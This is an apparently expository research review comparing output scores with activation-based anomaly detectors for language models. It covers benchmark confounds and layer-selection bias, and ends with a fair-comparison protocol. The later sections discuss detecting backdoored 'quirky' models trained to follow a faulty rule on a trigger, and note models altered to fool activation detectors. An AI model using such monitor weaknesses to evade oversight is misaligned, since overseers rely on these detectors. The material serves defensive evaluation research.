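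Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, built much larger diffusion models, with up to 3.4 billion parameters. They trained them on a billion hidden states from the middle layer of two Llama models. To train such a model, one mixes a hidden state $h$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in a random proportion $t$ and asks the network to predict the difference between them:

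$$h_t = (1-t)\,h + t\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{target} = \epsilon - h$$

The network can do this well only if it has learned what hidden states usually look like. Luo and colleagues therefore suggest that a high prediction error might flag unusual hidden states, but they did not test this. They used the models to interpret hidden states and to correct ones altered to steer the output. ReSCOPED, published three months later, tests the general idea with a far smaller network and a different score.

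They also replaced the hidden states of Llama 8B with versions rebuilt by an SAE, which raised the language model's loss by 0.20. Using versions that their diffusion model had partly noised and then restored raised it by only 0.05. Some of an SAE's reconstruction error on ordinary text therefore comes from the SAE's own limits, which adds noise to any detector that uses the error.

A better model of hidden states would not necessarily make a better detector. Barkley and colleagues list image results in which one diffusion model had an AUROC of only 0.091 because, like the earlier image models, it assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to ordinary photographs. A detector based on prediction error could fail in the same way on repetitive or formulaic text, so it would probably have to flag unusually low errors too.

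## Whether activation scores win under a fair comparison

An activation score may beat entropy because hidden states contain more information, and also because researchers gave it reference texts, labelled examples or a choice of 32 layers. Published comparisons often mix these causes, but an experiment can separate them.

### When surprisal is the label

Suppose a researcher labels a text unusual if its mean surprisal is above 4 nats, and then tests which score best detects unusual texts. Mean surprisal gets an AUROC of 1.0 because the labels are defined by it, so this result is no reason to prefer surprisal to an activation score.

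Entropy counts as a predictor here because the model computes it before processing the token being scored. A hidden state recorded at that point is also a fair predictor, but one recorded at the scored token isn't, because the model has already processed that token.

The same leak affects longer stretches. If the label is the mean loss over 50 tokens, the entropy before the tenth token already depends on the previous nine, whose losses count toward the label. The cleanest solution is to compute every score on the first part of a text and the label on the rest. Surprisal is then a valid predictor too, since the loss on the first 100 tokens doesn't determine the loss on the next 100. If the label is the text's source, this circularity doesn't arise, and every score can use the whole text.

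### Reference texts and labelled examples

Unlike plain entropy, Mahalanobis distance needs a set of ordinary texts for reference, and the choice of texts can greatly affect its results. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested detectors of harmful behaviour by language models. Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili samples. Adding 20 such samples to the reference data reduced this to 7.6%, and the detector still caught about as many of the harmful cases.

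Output scores can use the same reference texts. For example, one can compute the mean surprisal, mean entropy, mean MSP and 90th percentile of surprisal for each reference text, fit a Gaussian to these four numbers, and score new texts by their Mahalanobis distance. This detector would flag text that is too predictable as well as text that is too surprising. The combined entropy score of Villani and colleagues, which uses reference answers, did best among the output methods that need only one answer and was statistically indistinguishable from methods that sample several answers.

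Labelled examples can be an even bigger advantage. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers on labelled hidden states and compared them with untrained entropy and perplexity. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.31 for entropy and 0.30 for perplexity. Reversing the scores would have given 0.69 and 0.70, so both baselines contained information about hallucinations. On the paper's other three datasets, their AUROCs were close to 0.5 with or without reversal.

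### The best of 32 layers

Suppose an activation score has a true AUROC of 0.75 at each of 32 layers. With about 130 texts in each group, the measured values would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.03. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 values would on average be 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.81. On new texts, the chosen layer would fall back to 0.75. Choosing the best of several output scores also inflates the measured AUROC, but with three scores the gain would be only about 0.025.

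Real layers gain less than this because their errors are correlated. They process the same texts, and each hidden state contains much of the previous one. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and any two layers have an error correlation of $\rho$, the average gain from picking the best of 32 is

$$2.07\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.03, the gain is 0.028 if the correlation is 0.8 and 0.020 if it is 0.9. A larger test set also reduces the gain. With 1,000 texts in each group, $\sigma$ would be about 0.011, and the gain would be only 0.02 even if the layers were independent.

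*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this bias in models of brain recordings, across 36 combinations of model, dataset and starting weights. Choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer beat the output only when the researchers chose it on the test data. A real advantage remained in 11. The largest advantage, 0.202, also appeared in an untrained copy of the model, so it came from the architecture rather than training.

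*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for texts that violate written rules, such as data-protection law. The detector takes the difference between the average hidden states of compliant and violating texts and measures how far a new text lies in that direction. The paper used a different control, random directions with the same opportunities for selection. On seven benchmarks, these reached AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.71. An AUROC of 0.7 at a hand-picked layer may therefore be weak evidence that a detector works, although the real detector reached 0.95 on the benchmark where random directions did best.

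To avoid selection bias, Sadhu and colleagues used 40% of the data to find the direction, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for the test. There are other ways to keep the test data out of the choice:

- *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses cross-validation on the training data and takes the earliest layer with the highest AUROC.
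- *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) chooses the layer on other datasets and keeps it fixed for the target dataset.
- *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) includes a version that always uses the layer 60% of the way through the model, which the researchers decided before running the experiments.

The choice of layer hardly matters when detection scores are nearly the same across layers, as they were for three of the four model families in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, two of the detectors fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. Layer 22, chosen on validation data, gave 0.975.

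### Length, topic and vocabulary

A detector may respond to simple differences between the two groups of texts, such as length. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested whether answer length alone could detect claims that the source documents don't support. The AUROC was 0.71 for question answering, but 0.52 for summaries and 0.48 for text written from structured data, so the effect of length needs to be checked separately for each task.

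Vocabulary can be just as informative as activations. Sadhu and colleagues tested their activation direction on each of eleven text collections after fitting it on the other ten. Its average AUROC was 0.728, the same as that of a classifier that only counts words. The activation detector was evidently doing more than counting words, though, because the two did well on different collections. On cases about regulations, the activation detector scored 0.783 and the word counter 0.523. On legal questions, the activation detector scored 0.549 and the word counter 0.865.

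Topic can distort results when a test combines several tasks. If 90% of the answers in one task are wrong and 10% in another, a detector that recognises only the task would have an AUROC of 0.90 on the combined data but 0.50 within each task.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this problem in the RAGTruth benchmark. They examined ReDeEP, which uses a model's attention and internal vectors to detect claims that conflict with the source documents. For Llama 2 7B, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.732 on the whole benchmark, but 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on text from structured data. False claims were by far most common in the last task, where they appeared in 86% of answers. Flagging every answer from that task and no others scored 0.712 on the whole benchmark.

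Hidden states can still be useful on RAGTruth. *Grounding Probes* trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of separate models that read the answers, and the classifiers' AUROCs within each of the three tasks ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. Reporting each task separately would have kept readers from overrating or underrating hidden states.

Word frequency should have its own control because it can drive density scores in the lower layers, as Li, Zhu and colleagues found with BERT-type models. If an activation score doesn't improve detection beyond what a text's length and mean surprisal under a word-count model achieve together, it is finding rare words with more compute than the task needs.

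### Output detectors that use the whole distribution

Entropy and MSP each reduce the whole next-token distribution to one number. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, developed a detector that can use more of it. Their version without reference texts measures the Rényi divergence between each next-token distribution and a uniform one, then averages over the output. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this divergence is

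$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,u) = \ln V - H_\alpha(p)$$

where $H_\alpha$ is the Rényi entropy, so the score is a relative of ordinary entropy.

The other version does use reference texts. It averages all the next-token distributions for an output into a single distribution $\bar p$, and does the same for each reference text. The score is the smallest divergence from any of the reference distributions $r$:

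$$\min_{r}\; D_\alpha(r\,\|\,\bar p)$$

This gives the output detector the same kind of help that Mahalanobis distance gets. The researchers tested both versions on translation and dialogue models from before 2023. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Score | Uses reference texts | Unfamiliar language | Unfamiliar domain | Unfamiliar dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | No | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
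| MSP | No | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Rainproof | No | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Rainproof | Yes | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The better version of Rainproof beat Mahalanobis distance in every column. But picking a version after seeing the results is the same kind of selection as picking a layer after seeing them. The version with reference texts also lost on unfamiliar languages.

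Mahalanobis distance was not at its best here either, because it used a single Gaussian and only the last layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input. The researchers themselves criticise the use of a single Gaussian, because their plots of hidden states show several clusters. Suppose half of the ordinary texts lie near −3 on some coordinate and half near +3. A text at 0 would then score as ordinary because it is near the Gaussian's mean, even though no ordinary text is there. For a classifier, one can fit a Gaussian to each class, but a text generator has no obvious classes. A mixture of Gaussians or the distance to the nearest reference texts might work better.

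The Rainproof paper also tested BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, treating German as an unfamiliar language. Rainproof with reference texts scored 0.71, Mahalanobis distance 0.66 and MSP 0.59. None would be very useful in practice, because catching 95% of the German sentences meant falsely flagging at least 80% of the others.

The best detector was not the best filter for bad translations. Removing the sentences flagged by likelihood raised average translation quality from 48.1 to 55.3 on a 100-point scale (BLEU), and removing those flagged by Rainproof without reference texts raised it to 54.8. Filtering with Mahalanobis distance raised it by only 2.2 points, because this removed many unfamiliar sentences that the model translated well.

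Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, trained a detector on the full sequence of output distributions. Their detector, LOS-Net, is a small transformer with about a million parameters. At each position, it receives the 1,000 largest probabilities in order, the probability of the actual token and that token's rank. The table shows AUROCs for detecting wrong answers. The simple scores are means, minima and maxima of logits or probabilities, and the fourth column is for networks that received only the actual tokens' probabilities and ranks.

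| Model | Dataset | Best simple score | Trained on actual tokens | LOS-Net | Trained on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| | IMDB | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| | Movies | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| | IMDB | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| | Movies | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The hidden-state classifier beat the best simple score in every case, by as much as 0.35. It clearly beat LOS-Net only for Llama 3 on HotpotQA. Most of its apparent advantage therefore came from training on labels and using more than one number per token. But a network as powerful as LOS-Net might extract more information from the hidden states, so this doesn't prove that hidden states and outputs are equally informative.

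LOS-Net also works with much less of the distribution. For Mistral on HotpotQA, using only the ten largest probabilities lowered its AUROC from 0.729 to 0.718. This matters because some online services return only a short list of probabilities.

When Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied the method to new models or datasets without further training, it did not beat the simple probability scores at detecting wrong answers. After some training on the new data, it beat the best of those scores in 15 of 18 cases when the dataset changed and in 15 of 18 when the model changed.

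### How activation detectors transfer

Activation detectors can also transfer poorly to new data. Dubanowska and colleagues tuned several on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a different set of questions. AUROC was 0.516 for ReDeEP, 0.514 for a linear classifier and 0.552 for SAPLMA, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers did not test output scores the same way, so these results don't show whether activation or output scores transfer better.

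Sadhu and colleagues' detector transferred to new collections of a familiar kind but not to new kinds. When they left out a whole group of collections, the AUROC on that group was 0.55 for safety and 0.48 for compliance. Thresholds transferred even worse than rankings, and using one threshold for all domains raised the false-positive rate to between 77% and 94%.

Detectors that learn only from ordinary examples might do better, since they can't overfit to a particular kind of unusual example. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this on unusual behaviour. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag cases where a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, without assuming a particular cause.

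Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained to answer correctly when a question mentioned a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned a name from another. The detectors were trained on easy questions with names from the first group and tested on hard questions with new names from both groups. The table shows AUROCs for detectors that had no access to the test questions beforehand.

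| Questions about | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Llama had learned the faulty rule for city populations, but the detectors barely picked up when the model was using that rule. Changing the formula for the activation score didn't help much, because the scores from different activation detectors were closely related. Across datasets and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for a count of SAE features that had never been active on the reference questions.

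Access to unlabelled test questions helped. The best detector with access averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, compared with 0.852 and 0.762 for the best without it. Using such a detector in practice would mean collecting a batch of suspicious cases before judging any of them.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) avoids hidden states and instead estimates how well a set of trusted examples accounts for the model's behaviour on a new input. This method had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model. It also worked on models altered to fool activation detectors. However, planted triggers may be easier to find than naturally unusual text.

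### Combining layers instead of choosing one

An earlier update from EleutherAI, the research group behind the "quirky" experiments, shows how much a detector's performance can depend on the layer. The table gives AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B. One column averages the AUROCs of separate layers, and the other gives the AUROC of a single score that combines the layers.

| Questions about | Average layer | Combined score |
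|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.635 | 1.000 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.821 | 0.988 |
| Multiplication | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.546 | 0.568 |

Combining layers can't create information that none of them provides, as the last row suggests. It can also make detection worse. With a detector based on the estimated effects of switching off attention heads, individual layers averaged 0.759 on hemispheres, but the combined score was only 0.666.

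Darrin and colleagues combined layers more systematically in their 2024 work on text classifiers. Their method gives a text one anomaly score per layer and treats the list of scores as a new vector. A second anomaly detector then compares this vector with those of the training texts. The method requires no unusual examples and no choice of layer.

The best combination used cosine similarity at every layer and averaged an AUROC of 0.99 over about 180 pairs of datasets. Cosine similarity at the last layer alone averaged 0.92, and MSP averaged 0.83. The combination also beat an oracle that picked the best layer for each pair, but it was the best of two dozen combinations, so some of its lead may be luck. Results also depend on how the layers are combined. For Mahalanobis distance, the last layer alone scored 0.92, a plain average over layers scored 0.74, and an isolation forest scored 0.94.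 Distances have different scales at different layers, so a few layers can dominate a plain average.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by standardising each layer's score before combining them. It scores the change in hidden state from one layer to the next. It uses every layer because signs of a backdoor appeared in the middle layers of Llama 3 but in the late layers of Gemma 2. If labels are available, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) offers a simpler option. It trains a classifier at every layer, keeps the five with the best cross-validated AUROC and averages their predictions.

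### A protocol for an open model

Someone with a graphics card and an open base model could run a fair comparison as follows.

1. **Define "unusual" first.** Name the ordinary source and at least four unusual ones. If the label is high loss, compute all scores on the first 128 tokens of each text and the label on the next 128.
2. **Split the data.** Use separate ordinary texts for reference, selection, thresholds and the final test. Keep two of the unusual sources for the final test only. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, collect at least 20,000 reference texts, because a covariance matrix needs many more texts than coordinates.
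3. **Run the model once.** Cut all texts to the same number of tokens and use a temperature of 1. Save the surprisal, entropy, MSP and 100 largest probabilities at each position, along with the average hidden state at every layer.
4. **Give both sides the same reference texts.** On the output side, fit a Gaussian to several summary scores and try Rainproof. On the activation side, compute Mahalanobis distance at each layer, at a fixed 60% of depth, and combined over standardised layers. Use the selection data to choose the layer, the detector and the direction of each score.
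5. **Add simple controls.** Test word counts, mean word frequency and random directions with the same choice of layers. Include length as well if the texts differ in length. An untrained copy of the model shows how much comes from the architecture.
6. **Repeat the contest with labels.** Train the same type of classifier on output features, on hidden states and on both together, using the same examples.
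7. **Test once.** Report AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% detection for each unusual source. To compare two detectors, resample the test texts 1,000 times and compute the difference in AUROC each time. Resampling the same texts for both detectors removes much of the shared noise.

Activation scores win if they beat the best output detector on the unusual sources held back for the final test and the middle 95% of the resampled differences lies above zero. The classifiers are a separate test of whether adding hidden states to the output features improves detection on those sources, which is possible even if neither type of score wins on its own.
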